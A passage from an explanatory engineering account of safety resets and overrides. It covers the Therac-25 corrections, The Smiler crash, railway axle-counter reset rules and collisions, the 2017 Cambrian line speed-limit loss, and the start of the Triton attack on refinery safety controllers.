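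The FDA and AECL took longer to agree on the P key. AECL's first plan, in June 1986, would have made all 64 numbered malfunctions suspend treatment. Under a later version, some dose-rate and beam-tilt malfunctions would still only have paused it. The FDA regarded these as safety interlocks because they concerned dose measurement, and insisted that they suspend treatment too. AECL agreed in December, more than a year after the Canadian bureau had asked for much the same change. In February 1987, after the second Yakima accident, the FDA asked AECL to recommend that clinics stop using the machine for routine treatment until AECL had completed an approved set of corrections.

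The final plan, dated 21 July 1987, included several changes that affected resets and what could happen after them:

| Correction | Effect |
|---|---|
| Every interruption related to dose measurement suspends treatment | P no longer clears these stops, and the operator must re-enter all the settings |
| A hardware circuit shuts off the beam after one excessive pulse | A bad restart delivers far less radiation, even if the software is wrong |
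| A potentiometer, a sensor whose electrical output changes as the turntable rotates, measures its position | Operators can see where the turntable is without relying only on the microswitches |
| The beam cannot start in the field-light position or between positions | A completed reset does not override a misplaced turntable |
| Clear messages replace the malfunction numbers | The operator has a better idea of what stopped the machine |

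Re-entering the settings helps mainly by interrupting a habit. It gives the operator time to notice a problem or call someone, and it clears old values that may be wrong. But it does not measure anything in the treatment room, so an operator who types the right prescription after a fault still has not confirmed the position of the turntable. If the machine had kept stopping 40 times a day, staff would also have had a strong reason to look for another shortcut.

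No reset rule could have prevented the first exposure at Tyler, which came before any stop. Cutting the limit on retries to three made no difference there or in the second Yakima accident, because each operator pressed P only once. The single-pulse circuit addressed the exposure more directly, because it could shut off the beam after one pulse without relying on the software. The earlier software needed three consecutive high readings, which took about 0.3 seconds, before it shut off the beam.

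That circuit still depended on the ion chambers for its measurements. When the turntable was in the field-light position, no chamber was in the beam's path, so the circuit might not have detected an excessive pulse. The potentiometer and the turntable interlocks protected against this. AECL's quality assurance manager said that the changes already planned after Tyler would have prevented the second Yakima accident, but the FDA still required a hardware interlock on the turntable.

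On the corrected machine, the operator still cleared a suspend at the keyboard, so the reset was not fully confirmed by hardware. The independent checks came later, just before or just after the beam started. This timing may be safer for the patient, because the turntable can move after a reset. In the Yakima accident, the turntable was supposed to move after the operator had finished positioning the patient, so checking it earlier would have proved little.

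### One bug and one fix

AECL's explanations show why Leveson and Turner warn against attributing an accident to a single cause. After Hamilton, the company blamed a microswitch and claimed a 100,000-fold improvement. That claim later helped persuade staff at Yakima that their first injured patient could not have received an overdose. After Tyler, AECL identified the editing fault, but before it had installed the correction, the separate fault in the counter injured another patient at Yakima. AECL had found something worth repairing each time, but that was not a good reason to trust the rest of the machine.

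AECL submitted test results to show that it had corrected the editing fault, but an FDA reviewer noticed that they appeared to prove the opposite. AECL replied that the software worked and that a technician had filled in the form incorrectly. That may well have been true, but the company had sent the results to its regulator without noticing the contradiction.

Leveson and Turner list wider causes, including poor follow-up of reported incidents, weak software engineering, unrealistic risk estimates and the removal of hardware interlocks. They had to infer much about AECL's methods from correspondence and testimony. A single programmer wrote the software, and a lawsuit was settled before lawyers could question that person. Their account of the Tyler code relies on AECL's description, which they say leaves some questions unanswered. The evidence is therefore stronger for what the two known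 faults did than for why AECL failed to find them.

They also reject the conclusion that dangerous machines should contain no software. They recommend treating software as one component that can fail, and making sure that its failure alone cannot cause a catastrophe. *Accident prevention in radiotherapy*, a review of accidents in the field, likewise concludes that safety cannot rely on software alone. For AECL's final safety analysis, an outside consultant inspected the code that controlled beam scanning and energy selection. The consultant found no path that would make it act incorrectly, but the code was too complex for the inspection to give much confidence, so AECL added interlocks for both functions that did not depend on the computer.

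## The Smiler, 2015, and how railways clear a blocked track section

The Therac-25's software let operators resume treatment while the machine was in a dangerous state. By contrast, on 2 June 2015 the control system of The Smiler, a roller coaster at the Alton Towers theme park in Staffordshire, England, correctly stopped a train carrying 16 passengers because an empty train was standing on the track ahead. Engineers mistakenly overrode the stop, and the passenger train ran into the empty one.

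Roller coasters and railways divide their track into block sections, and only one train may occupy a section at a time. A block stays closed to other trains while the equipment shows it as occupied, and anyone who reopens it by hand has to decide that no train is there. The company that ran The Smiler had no written procedure for making that decision. Railway staff face the same decision whenever a track sensor miscounts, and their rules specify the evidence they need.

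### A fifth train

The Smiler could run up to five trains on its 1,170-metre track, according to the judge who sentenced the company in *Regina (HSE) v Merlin Attractions Operations Limited* (Chambers, 2016). A PLC kept the trains apart. In normal mode, it indicated when the ride operator could send a train out of the station, and the train then moved automatically from block to block. The PLC halted any train that was about to enter an occupied block, an action called a block stop.

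A block stop prevents a collision, but a train carrying passengers could still leave the station while another was stranded further round the track, as long as the blocks immediately ahead were free.

When the system showed a fault, the ride operator called the engineers, who put the ride into maintenance mode and took control. After a repair they would send a train round to check that the track was clear, then reset the system to normal mode.

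Around midday on 2 June, four trains were running when a fault occurred. The engineers fixed it and also added a fifth train. A second team came to help. They sent an empty train round to check the track, but it stopped between the first and second lifts. They had to move it manually. Another empty train failed to get through a looping stretch called the Cobra Roll and rolled back into a valley, a low point in the track. Chambers attributed both failures to a headwind.

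Staff then sent out another train with passengers on board. The PLC stopped it before the block where the empty train was standing. The engineers thought that the stop was related to the earlier fault, which they had already fixed. They also thought that the empty train had returned, because they had seen four trains in the station. The ride had four trains before the fault, and they did not realise that it now had five. Like the operators who pressed P on the Therac-25, they overrode the stop because they thought its cause was harmless.

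An expert compared the collision's energy to that of a one-and-a-half-ton family car travelling at 90 miles per hour. The wreckage trapped all 16 passengers about 20 feet above the ground, at a 45-degree angle. Seventeen minutes passed before anyone called the emergency services, and rescuers took four to five hours to free everyone. Two passengers, aged 17 and 19, needed partial leg amputations.

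### Checks that would have found the empty train

The engineers could have discovered their mistake in at least four ways:

| Check | What it would have shown | What the check depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Count the trains | Five in use, but only four accounted for | Everyone knowing that the number had changed |
| Look at the cameras | A stationary train in the valley | A camera covering that part of the track, which one did |
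| Walk along the track | The same train, seen directly | Time, and a view of every stretch |
| Wait for the empty train to return | It never came back | Telling it apart from the other trains |

The cameras would have been the quickest check, because they covered most of the track and the control room displayed their pictures. The last check was already part of the engineers' routine. Sending a train round an empty track is a good physical test, but it shows that the track is clear only if the train returns, and that day the test train did not return and blocked the track.

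No written system of work required any of these checks before an override. The prosecution's expert, Stephen Flanagan, found that the company had not analysed the task or carried out a suitable risk assessment. It had relied on the manufacturer's initial training and hoped the engineers who received it would pass it on to the others. Chambers thought a written procedure, with one supervisor in overall charge and a structured check of the track before each reset, would easily have prevented the accident.

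The engineers' override was a reset that could clear the block stop whether or not the block was empty. Connecting the pigtails on Forrestal likewise did not depend on the condition that made it safe.

### Human error or a missing procedure

The company, Merlin, first blamed its staff. According to StrategicRISK's *No technical or mechanical problems found with ride*, a spokeswoman told the BBC that staff had misunderstood a shutdown message and restarted the ride manually. The park's formal statement of 24 November 2015 attributed the crash to "human error culminating in the manual override of the ride safety control system". *Alton Towers Resort confirm human error as cause of The Smiler incident* (2015), on the fan site TowersTimes, printed the statement in full, along with the company's claim that staff had not followed "the appropriate protocols".

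Merlin pleaded guilty the following April to a health and safety offence. By its sentencing in September 2016, it had accepted the prosecution's case that the underlying fault was the lack of a structured system. Chambers rejected the earlier explanation, saying "Human error was not the cause". He said the engineers were doing their best within a flawed system, and that Merlin's willingness to blame its employees had tainted its earlier acceptance of responsibility.

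Merlin and HSE, which investigated the crash, agree about what the engineers did but explain it differently. The Institution of Mechanical Engineers' *Alton Towers owner Merlin Group fined £5m for Smiler crash* (2016) reports that HSE described "a whole series of unchecked mistakes, not just one push of a button". HSE found no fault in the track, the cars or the control system, and identified the root cause as a lack of detailed, robust arrangements for making safety-critical decisions. This is a better explanation than Merlin's because it accounts for why nobody caught the mistakes. Disciplining or retraining the engineers might have been enough if they had ignored a good procedure, but there was no such procedure, so other engineers could have made the same mistakes on another windy day.

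Merlin's lawyers argued that the accident was very unlikely because block resets were rare and the combination of an extra train, a false assumption and a train full of passengers was exceptional. The judge thought this too narrow, because the risk arose whenever engineers reset a block after a train had stopped. The wind had stopped two trains on that day alone, and Flanagan listed other possible causes of a stoppage. Merlin supplied no full record of its block resets, which made it harder to show that they were rare and left the court to infer how common they were.

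The judge considered that the ride had exposed many thousands of people to the risk since it opened in May 2013. He also took into account a 2012 conviction for a similar offence, which followed a death at Warwick Castle and involved a failure to assess risk. The starting point in the sentencing guideline was £2.4 million. He set the fine at £7.5 million, then reduced it by a third to £5 million for the guilty plea.

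### Reset buttons that make staff inspect the track

In a November 2015 statement, which InterPark's *Alton Towers investigation complete* attributes to Merlin, the park promised changes including more cameras and "additional manual reset buttons around the track". Staff would have to inspect each section and verify it was clear before anyone could authorise a restart. A senior member of staff would have to authorise every manual override and be present for it. TowersTimes adds that the park installed wind monitors on top of the station and at the peak of the first lift.

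The reset buttons address the engineers' mistake most directly. Someone who has to visit the valley before the ride can restart will probably notice a train there, even if they think all the trains are in the station. Like the second reset button inside a robot cell, the buttons still rely on the person pressing them to look.

The senior member of staff adds less independent evidence, because a supervisor who also believed the ride had four trains would have approved the override. The supervisor's presence may still help by interrupting the work and giving one person overall responsibility, which Chambers thought the ride had lacked.

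Merlin also fitted a device that monitors whether a train has failed to complete a block. Chambers noted that other rides already had one. The PLC had already detected the empty train and stopped the next one, so the device mainly helps by identifying the problem sooner and more clearly. For example, it could start a timer when a train enters a block and raise an alarm if the train has not left in time. Such an alarm would have sounded while the passengers were still in the station, and engineers could not easily have mistaken it for one left over from an earlier fault.

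### How an axle counter blocks a section

Railways have a similar problem with the axle counters they use to detect trains. A sensor at each end of a block registers each passing axle and its direction. If the number counted in equals the number counted out, the system shows the block as clear.

Suppose a freight train with 100 axles passes through a block, but the sensor at the far end misses one axle. The system has counted 100 in and 99 out, so the block stays closed although it is empty. This is fail-safe, but trains cannot run normally until someone resets the counter. The reset sets the count to zero, and it can do so even when a train is still in the block.

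*Resetting of Frauscher Axle Counter Systems* (2024), a standard from the Australian Rail Track Corporation (ARTC), explains why the counter's own reading cannot justify resetting it. A "clear" indication is correct only if the block was empty when counting began, the same number of axles have since entered and left, and nothing has got onto the track between the sensors, as a vehicle that drives on both roads and rails could. The counter checks only that the two numbers match, so the standard requires independent evidence that the block is clear.

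It also deals with repeated alarms like those that wore down the Therac-25's operators. If staff have to reset a section several times within a couple of train runs, they must find and eliminate the cause.

### Evidence for each kind of reset

The main types of reset differ in what happens immediately afterwards and in how much evidence staff need first. ARTC's versions work broadly as follows:

| Type | Effect | Physical evidence |
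|---|---|---|
| Immediate | The block becomes clear at once | An independent detection system, a direct inspection of the whole block, or a train that has travelled its full length |
| Conditional, after the last axle went out | The signal stays red until a train has passed through | The crew of the last train confirm that it is complete; the next train passes at caution |
| Conditional, after the last axle came in or the power returned | The signal stays red until a train has passed through | The same, and a technician on site checks the track as far as reasonably possible |
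| Preparatory | The block stays closed until a train has passed through | The number of axles counted in and out matches, and the crew report that the train has left |

An immediate reset needs the strongest evidence because the next train may enter at normal speed. If one person can't see the whole block at once, the inspector can travel along it, but the network controller must know that no train has entered since the inspection began. If the inspection is done by train, an authorised person on board must report when the train enters the block and again after it leaves. The second report must confirm that the train was complete, because a train that had broken in two could have left wagons in the block.

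Conditional resets use the direction of the last axle to help judge whether a train is still in the section. If the axle was entering, a train is quite likely to still be there. If it was leaving, a miscount is more likely, but not certain. A power failure may erase the record of the axle's direction. A restart can also erase other safety information, as when a signalling computer on Britain's Cambrian line restarted without its speed limits in 2017.

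After a conditional reset, the controller can move the points, the movable rails that direct trains from one track to another, but the entry signal stays red. The controller tells the next driver to pass the signal and be prepared to stop short of any obstruction. Once that train has passed through and the counter has worked correctly, the signal returns to normal.

Britain has a similar rule. In *Axle counters*, a discussion on a forum for users of a signalling simulator, TUT (2021) quotes operating instructions that require staff to caution the first train through after a successful reset. The driver must then report on the state of the line. A forum is weak evidence for how railways apply the rule, but the contributors could not agree on when the instructions also require someone to examine the line, and one described them as some of the worst drafted he had seen. A signaller who has to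 interpret such a rule during a disruption may get it wrong.

A preparatory reset takes the same idea further. When the system accepts the request, it changes the block's status from "disturbed" to "awaiting a sweep train", rather than to clear, and starts a new count. The next train, the sweep train, then drives through, and the system clears the block if as many axles leave as entered. The sweep train physically verifies that the track is clear, much as The Smiler's empty trains should have done, but the reset cannot finish until the sensors at the far end have registered a train leaving. A comparable rule would have kept The Smiler closed while the second empty train was in the valley.

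ARTC also specifies how people operate some reset switches. At a level crossing, the switch is in a locked housing that retains the key while the housing is open. The operator holds the switch left for at least one second, then right for at least one second, and lets it return to the centre. A stuck contact cannot produce this sequence, and the operator has to be at the crossing to perform it.

Other resets need two people. In one version, the controller requests the reset and a technician beside the track has to hold down a button within 60 seconds. In another, the second person is a supervisor in the control centre, at a panel some distance from the controller's. The technician is the better safeguard, because a supervisor may rely on the same display as the controller. ARTC discourages resets that a remote signaller can make alone and that take effect immediately and unconditionally. It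 allows them in new works only if a risk assessment supports them.

Under the standard, designers should also consider resets that reduce human error, including automatic ones. For an automatic reset, a second counted section covers at least the same track as the faulty one. If the second section shows no train, the system can reset the faulty one without human help, so the software still relies on a separate physical measurement to clear the block. The independence of this measurement depends on the equipment, because a power failure that disturbs both sections leaves no evidence from either.

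### Dieburg, 2022: an inspection of the wrong train

On 19 May 2022 a German dispatcher made a physical check before he reset an axle counter, but he checked the wrong train. The mistake led to a collision near Dieburg, in Hesse, that killed a driver.

Two freight trains, numbered 46192 and 42174, were travelling towards Dieburg. *Train collision Altheim (Hesse) halt* (2023), an excerpt from the official investigation, traces the accident to the system that displayed train numbers to dispatchers. When a dispatcher at Babenhausen cancelled a route for 42174, the system wrongly moved that train's number forward and overwrote the number of 46192, which was ahead of it. Train 46192 continued without a number and produced a blank entry on the display when it reached the next block, section 34. The Babenhausen dispatcher deleted the entry, although he was not responsible for that section.

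The dispatcher at Dieburg now saw an occupied block with no train number. He assumed the axle counter had a fault. The rules for such a fault required him to make sure that the same train had entered and left the block, so he planned to use train 42174. He should have stopped it at the station's entry signal and confirmed its number and location before letting it in.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:26 | The dispatcher sets the entry signal to proceed without first identifying the train |
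| Shortly afterwards | Train 46192, which has been waiting there for about 21 minutes, enters the station |
| By 03:34 | He observes the end of 46192 and takes it for the end of 42174 |
| 03:32 and 03:35 | He asks the driver of 42174 for his location |
| 03:34 | He resets section 34, where 42174 still is |
| About 04:04 | The next train, 60101, hits the stationary 42174 |

The dispatcher observed the end of the train properly, but seeing the last vehicle pass is good evidence that a whole train has left only if the observer knows which train it is. He had noticed that the train arrived too soon and too fast for one whose driver was supposed to be proceeding on sight. He then called the driver of 42174, who repeatedly gave a clear and correct location. The dispatcher trusted the number display instead and tried to persuade the driver that he was somewhere else. The collision came half an hour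 after the reset.

The number display appeared on the same screens as the secure indications but was not a secure part of the signalling system. The investigators concluded that staff must not intervene in secure signalling based solely on such a display. The axle counter had correctly detected that the block was occupied, and The Smiler's PLC had correctly stopped the passenger train. In both cases, people were wrong about where the trains were and treated a correct warning as a fault.

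An earlier accident in Finland followed a similar pattern. On 2 February 2011 a freight train was waiting outside Nurmes station when a track fault made it look as if the train had arrived. The traffic controller reset the axle counter and sent a locomotive along the same track, where it hit the waiting train and injured two people. He had spoken to the waiting driver but did not realise where the train was. The Finnish Safety Investigation Authority (Onnettomuustutkintakeskus) recommended in *Tavarajunien yhteentörmäys Nurmeksessa 2.2.2011* (2023) that every axle counter should block an emergency reset unless the last axles counted were leaving the section. This condition would probably have prevented the reset at Nurmes, since the train had entered the section and not left it.

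The condition gives less protection when two trains are in the block, as can happen during a fault. If the last movement counted is the front train leaving, the final count is outward even though the other train is still there. The German investigators proposed that a second person, such as the driver, be required to confirm the result before the dispatcher can proceed. They also proposed that the first train after a fault be driven on sight, which would considerably reduce the damage from a wrong reset, though it would not make one less likely. Finally, they suggested the preparatory reset, which other railways already used.

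### Two trains counted as one

A preparatory reset had already failed to keep two trains apart in France. On 18 August 2017, a driver leaving a tunnel near La Redonne-Ensuès saw the red tail lights of another passenger train on the track ahead. He braked and stopped about 50 metres from it. According to the *La Redonne-Ensuès english summary* by BEA-TT, the French bureau that investigates land transport accidents, a signalman had authorised a driver to use the preparatory reset without first checking that the block was empty, and two trains were then in a block where the system had counted only one.

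The investigators noted that the trains had the same number of axles. An example with 12 axles per train shows why that matters:

| Event | Axles in the system's count | Axles actually in the block |
|---|---|---|
| Train A is in the block when the signalman prepares the reset | 0, awaiting a sweep train | 12 |
| Train B enters as the sweep train | 12 | 24 |
| Train A leaves | 0, so the block shows clear | 12 |

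The system would treat A's departure as B's and turn the entry signal green, so a third train could enter at full speed while B was still there. If A had 16 axles, the numbers would not match and the block would stay closed. The system counts the axles that leave but does not identify the train they belong to.

BEA-TT blamed the error partly on confusing and contradictory instructions and a poor understanding of how the preparatory reset worked. The signalman also had no good way to see where the trains were. These findings resemble those about The Smiler, although the French railway did have a procedure that would have kept the trains apart if the signalman had followed it.

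ARTC's version has another safeguard against this sequence. The controller must block the entry signal before the sweep train enters and keep it blocked until the crew report that their own train is completely clear. In the example, B's crew could not truthfully report this when A left, so the signal would stay blocked even though the count had returned to zero. At Dieburg, the driver of 42174 gave the dispatcher equally good information, but the dispatcher did not believe him.

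## Cambrian line, 2017: a signalling computer that restarted without its speed limits

On 20 October 2017, a driver's report contradicted the signallers' screen on the Cambrian Coast line in Wales, and a technician investigated. At Dieburg, by contrast, the dispatcher had trusted the display over the driver's account of his location. The Cambrian signalling system had sent trains no temporary speed limits since restarting the night before, although the screen showed every limit in force. Nobody was hurt. The main account is *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB).

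### Speed limits without signs

Since 2011 the Cambrian lines have used a pilot installation of the European Rail Traffic Management System, which has no lineside signals. A computer at Machynlleth, the radio block centre (RBC), sends each train permission to travel along a stretch of track, together with the speeds allowed there. A display in the cab shows the driver the maximum speed, and equipment on the train supervises it automatically. Most British lines also have trackside signs for temporary speed limits, and magnets between the rails that trigger a warning in the cab, but the Cambrian lines use neither for these limits.

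Drivers must still read about temporary speed limits in a weekly notice and report any that the display omits. But RAIB notes that the system's safety does not rely on drivers remembering these limits, and that staff trust the displayed speed so much that they may follow it instead of what they remember.

Signallers enter the limits through a separate system called GEST, which has a server and a terminal. The server sends the limits to the RBC, which reports back which limits it holds. On the terminal's screen, green flags mean the RBC is applying a limit, and red flags mean something has gone wrong.

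The seven temporary speed limits in force that October all protected level crossings where people would otherwise have had too little warning of an approaching train. Someone who can see 200 metres along the track, for example, has 24 seconds before a train at 30 km/h arrives, but nine seconds if the train is travelling at 80 km/h.

### What the restart cleared

Just after 23:00 on 19 October, equipment on a train at Machynlleth station requested part of a route that the train had already given up and that the RBC had allocated to another train. The RBC responded to the conflict by restarting its software, as its programmers had intended. Such restarts, which the engineers called rollovers, happened 10 to 12 times a year. Three trains waited while the signallers followed their usual procedure, and normal working resumed at about 23:19.

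In the terms used for factory machines, the conflict tripped the RBC, which then issued no permissions to move until a signaller clicked an icon to unlock it, a software-only reset. The restart had already acted as a different kind of reset, clearing the conflict. It also erased the temporary speed limits, because the RBC kept them in volatile memory, which loses its contents in a restart. The permanent limits were in non-volatile memory and survived.

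A restart can therefore clear protections as well as faults. The RBC took an empty list of temporary speed limits to mean that the line had none, much as an axle counter treats a count of zero as an empty block. According to a letter from the regulator's Oliver Stewart (2020), Network Rail, which owns the line, later told the regulator that "a rollover is not a fault" but a safe response to a conflict. That is fair for conflicting routes, but restarting was safe for the speed limits only if something restored them before the trains moved.

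GEST was supposed to detect the restart and send the RBC a fresh copy of the limits. The signallers then had to compare the flags on the screen with a printed list before unlocking the RBC. If the limits did not match, the software should have kept the unlock button disabled.

### Why the flags stayed green

The GEST server ran several small programs, called threads, side by side. One exchanged messages with the terminal and another with the RBC. Between them, the "Operation thread" passed on the limits and compared those in the RBC with those the signallers had entered. RAIB concluded that this middle thread had stopped:

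```
Signallers'       Terminal      Operation      RBC
screen    <---->  thread    X   thread     X   thread  <---->  RBC ----> trains
old limits        running       stopped        running         no limits
```

The two outer threads kept running and sent messages every half second to confirm that their links to the terminal and the RBC were intact. An alarm would have sounded if either link had failed, but nothing monitored the middle thread. The RBC received no speed limits, the terminal received no warning that they were missing, and the flags stayed green. The server also enabled the unlock button when it should not have.

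The failure left visible signs. After a normal restart, the flags turn red, disappear and return one by one in green as the limits reload. With the Operation thread stopped, they all return in green at once. But nobody had asked the signallers to watch the flags return. An "unknown exception" message would also have appeared briefly on a screen in an equipment room where no one normally worked, and neither the signallers' training nor the manual explained it.

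The thread probably stopped because of a corrupted database. GEST stored each limit in two formats, which were meant to carry the same identity code. Engineers from the supplier, Ansaldo STS, built a replica of the system in France and found that if the two codes differed, the thread could stop when it read the database. No other failure they tested matched the evidence. RAIB calls the cause only probable because staff deleted the database and overwrote logs while restoring the service.

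It is also unclear when the thread stopped. RAIB's main text places the failure during the restart, but the sequence in its appendix begins earlier, when one GEST server took over from another. If so, the thread could have been not running for up to three weeks while the RBC kept sending correct limits from its own memory. Signallers would have seen an error on their screen only if they had tried to change a limit.

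### The fourth driver

Passenger services began at 07:17 the next morning. The first three drivers to cross the affected line reported nothing. At about 10:02 the fourth train, the 08:52 from Machynlleth to Pwllheli, passed through a 30 km/h (19 mph) limit between Barmouth and Llanaber at about 80 km/h (50 mph). The automatic supervision did not intervene because it had no lower limit to enforce.

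This is the only train for which RAIB gives a speed. RAIB's interim report, *Loss of speed restrictions on the Cambrian line* (2018), explains that many of the missing limits were near stations or permanent limits, where trains were already going slowly. The danger was greatest at places like the crossing near Llanaber. The outcome could have been worse if one of the limits had been imposed because of damaged track.

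While talking to the signaller, the fourth driver mentioned that his display did not reflect the temporary speed limits. He could check the display against what he knew about the line, a comparison that no part of the signalling system had made.

The technician who investigated restarted the RBC at about 10:11, hoping that GEST would reload the limits. When this failed, the technician reset the GEST server and restarted the RBC again, also without success. These steps were reasonable, but a restart could not help while the part that reloaded the limits was broken. During the tests, staff ran a train along the line, and it received no limits although the flags on the screen were green.

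The technician eventually deleted the contents of the database on the advice of an Ansaldo engineer, and staff re-entered all the limits by hand. A test train then ran through the area at reduced speed while its driver checked that each limit appeared in the cab. Normal working resumed at 15:50.

### A second check that failed with the first

The design relied on the signallers comparing the screen with the printed list. Railway standards grade safety functions by safety integrity level, from 1 to 4. Sending speed limits to trains required level 4, or no more than about one dangerous failure in a billion hours. The RBC met that level, but GEST was designed only for level 2, so Ansaldo's designers added the visual check to compensate.

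That argument holds only if the screen and the upload fail independently. Suppose the upload fails once in 10,000 restarts and the screen wrongly shows green once in 1,000. If the failures are unrelated, they coincide once in 10 million restarts. But if whatever stops the upload also freezes the screen, they coincide once in 10,000, and the signallers' check adds no protection. On the Cambrian line both functions depended on the Operation thread, so this was a common-cause failure.

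The designers had intended the screen to show what the RBC held. But the Operation thread sent data to the terminal only when something changed, so silence could mean either that nothing had changed or that the thread had stopped. The terminal kept displaying the last state it had stored, much as the Therac-25's console showed the mode the operator had typed while the beam was set for another. A fail-safe gate switch avoids this problem because it signals "closed" only while current flows through it. The equivalent here would have been flags that turned red unless fresh data from the RBC kept them green.

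In *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast lines* (2019), a statement RAIB published with its report, chief inspector Simon French said more broadly that digital railways need to detect when they have failed and tell the signallers. A stopped thread cannot report its own failure, so something else has to detect it. RAIB suggests either monitoring the Operation thread or using separate paths to upload the limits and to report them back. Separate paths would protect better, because a monitor may not notice a thread that is still running but producing wrong results.

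### How the design passed its safety reviews

GEST was based on software for a high-speed line in Spain. Ansaldo's engineers in France wrote the requirements for the Cambrian version, and colleagues in Spain developed it. No requirement stated that the data for the screen had to take a different path from the upload, so the Spanish team probably didn't know that safety depended on keeping the paths separate.

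The project's hazard log came closer to identifying the problem, because it required the data on the screen always to match the data in the RBC. But the test assigned to this requirement did not show that the two would match, or that signallers would get a warning if the software failed.

European standards also provide for a generic product safety case, a document meant to prove that a reusable product meets a stated safety target. GEST did not have one. Ansaldo relied largely on work for a French high-speed line that was still under development. The independent assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, gave this gap its most serious rating and asked for evidence of a full independent assessment. Ansaldo sent a review by the French railway SNCF, and the assessor closed the query.

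Before the French line opened, its engineers moved the temporary speed limits into non-volatile memory, because maintenance staff in a different building from the signallers would otherwise have had to check the limits after every restart. The change happened to remove the weakness, but the Cambrian line kept the earlier arrangement. Ansaldo could have made the same change there later, but thought it unnecessary because the signallers were checking the screen.

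RAIB believes a rigorous product safety case would probably have exposed the flaw. This is plausible, although the hazard log already contained nearly the right requirement and testing still missed the problem. In *Investigating Software Failures*, RAIB inspector Richard Brown (2021) warns that commercial pressure can bias safety cases towards justifying a product instead of exposing its risks. He adds that independent assessors sample the evidence and do not examine the design and programming in depth. Network Rail, as the customer, also had a duty to review the requirements, but RAIB thinks it probably lacked the experience to do so rigorously.

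### Checks after the incident

Shortly after the incident, Machynlleth began requiring staff to enter every limit by hand after a restart and verify the limits with a test train. It later replaced this procedure with a second, deliberate restart. During that restart, staff checked the reload on the screen, then verified it with a separate data logger connected to the system's internal data lines. Maintenance staff also began checking every day that the RBC was transmitting the limits.

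| Check | Where it reads the limits | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the signallers' screen | GEST terminal | Any fault that affects both the upload and the screen |
| Test train | Display in the cab | A fault that begins after the train has passed |
| Data logger | Data lines inside the control centre | A fault between the RBC and the train |
| Daily check of transmission | Data that the RBC sends to trains | A loss that occurs between checks |

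The test train was the most complete check because it covered the whole path to the driver, but it was slow. The logger was a reasonable compromise. It still relied on stored data, but it didn't depend on the Operation thread. Its records confirmed that the RBC had held no limits on the night of the failure.

RAIB made five recommendations, two of which concerned how companies establish that safety-critical software is safe. RAIB asked Network Rail to adopt a mandatory procedure for its role as a customer, covering matters such as the reuse of existing products and the review of independent assessments. It asked Hitachi, which had taken over Ansaldo, to review its own safety processes, including how it identified missing independent data paths. The regulator accepted Hitachi's review in 2020. The first recommendation led to a new industry standard, which Stewart (2023) describes as a collection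 of practices that companies should already have been following. The standard may make those practices harder to overlook, but it adds little to them.

Under two other recommendations, Network Rail was to improve how the industry recorded and shared lessons from software failures, and to work with Hitachi on preserving data after an incident. A restart can erase evidence as well as protections. Stewart (2021) reports that a new instruction requires staff to save the data before restarting the system after a dangerous failure.

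The last recommendation asked Hitachi for a technical solution. The company moved the RBC's temporary limits into non-volatile memory, as on the French line, so GEST no longer has to restore them. According to Stewart (2024), the new system has been in use since May 2022, and tests showed that it had eliminated the 2017 failure. He acknowledges that testing cannot fully guarantee software, so the case for the software's integrity depends on compliance with development standards. The original project was supposed to follow earlier versions of the same standards. The new design still has a clear advantage because fewer things have to work correctly after a restart.

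HS1, the high-speed line between London and the Channel Tunnel, retains temporary speed limits by more physical means. In its response to the regulator, which Stewart reproduces, the line's operator describes switch panels in signalling rooms about every 14 kilometres. Staff can set a temporary limit, typically 80 or 160 km/h, on a panel and padlock the switch in place. The switch feeds directly into the equipment that controls train movements, so the limit survives a loss of power. If that equipment restarts, it also applies all its remotely controlled protections automatically, which leaves trains more restricted than before.

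## Triton, 2017: a safety controller with its key left in the wrong position

Like the signalling rooms on HS1, the safety controllers at Petro Rabigh, a refining and petrochemical company in Saudi Arabia, had a physical switch, in this case a key on the front panel. It was supposed to stop anyone changing a controller's program while the plant was running, but staff had left it in the position that allowed changes. In 2017 intruders used the company's network to tamper with the controllers, and the plant shut down twice. Staff restarted it after the first shutdown without discovering the intrusion. Investigators later named the malware Triton, Trisis or HatMan.

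### What the controllers and the key were for

A refinery's ordinary control system keeps temperatures, pressures and flows where the operators want them. A safety instrumented system is a separate set of controllers that shuts equipment down when the process exceeds its limits. If a furnace's flame goes out while gas keeps flowing, an explosive mixture could build up, so the safety controller closes the fuel valve, whatever the ordinary system is doing. *TRISIS Malware* (2017), a report by the industrial security company Dragos, explains that safety controllers usually act on the plant in a way that prevents the ordinary system from continuing.

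Petro Rabigh used Triconex controllers made by Schneider Electric. Each has three processors that run the same program and vote on the outputs in every cycle. If one processor's output differs from the other two, the controller takes that processor out of service. This protects well against a failing component but not against a bad program, because three healthy processors running it will produce the same outputs.

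According to Cisco, which analysed the malware, the controller accepts a new program by the normal procedure only when its key is in the PROGRAM position. Other positions, such as RUN, therefore lock out changes, and someone has to turn the key by hand to clear the lockout. This was meant to guarantee that someone had gone to the controller before its program changed. But a key left in PROGRAM, like a pigtail connected early on Forrestal, shows only that someone was there at some earlier time.

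### June: a shutdown treated as an equipment fault

Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), compiled from public reports, gives the most complete timeline. Intruders entered the company's office network by May 2017 through a poorly configured firewall. By 29 May they had reached a workstation that engineers used to program the safety controllers. On 2 June they loaded an early version of the malware. Within minutes a controller detected a fault, and the refinery shut down.

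The company called in the manufacturer, Schneider Electric. In Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known*, Julian Gutmanis, who later helped investigate the attack, said that Schneider collected logs and diagnostics, checked the machine's mechanics, studied the data in its own laboratory and dealt with what it thought was a mechanical problem. It found the shutdown system "fully functional again", and the plant resumed operations after about a week. Gutmanis added that there had been "a number of big red flags".

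CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019) identifies him as a responder to the second shutdown, so he must have reconstructed the June investigation afterwards. He called that investigation a missed opportunity to find the attackers and its scope "insufficient". E&E News reports that other analysts agreed. The Idaho timeline agrees too, but it is based on public reports and so is not independent confirmation. The details of the manufacturer's diagnosis are therefore less certain than the fact that the plant restarted with the intruders still in its network.

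A mechanical fault was a reasonable first guess, because the controller was about ten years old and nobody had yet publicly documented an attack aimed directly at a safety instrumented system. The mistake was to treat a working controller as evidence that the cause of the trip was gone, since sound hardware would have passed the same checks with an intruder's program in its memory. The technician at Hamilton had likewise found nothing wrong with the Therac-25.

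To rule out tampering, the engineers would have needed to compare the controller's program with an approved copy and account for every recent change. Ideally, the comparison would not rely on the controller to report its own contents, since altered software might misreport them. Someone would also have had to examine the workstation that could change the program.

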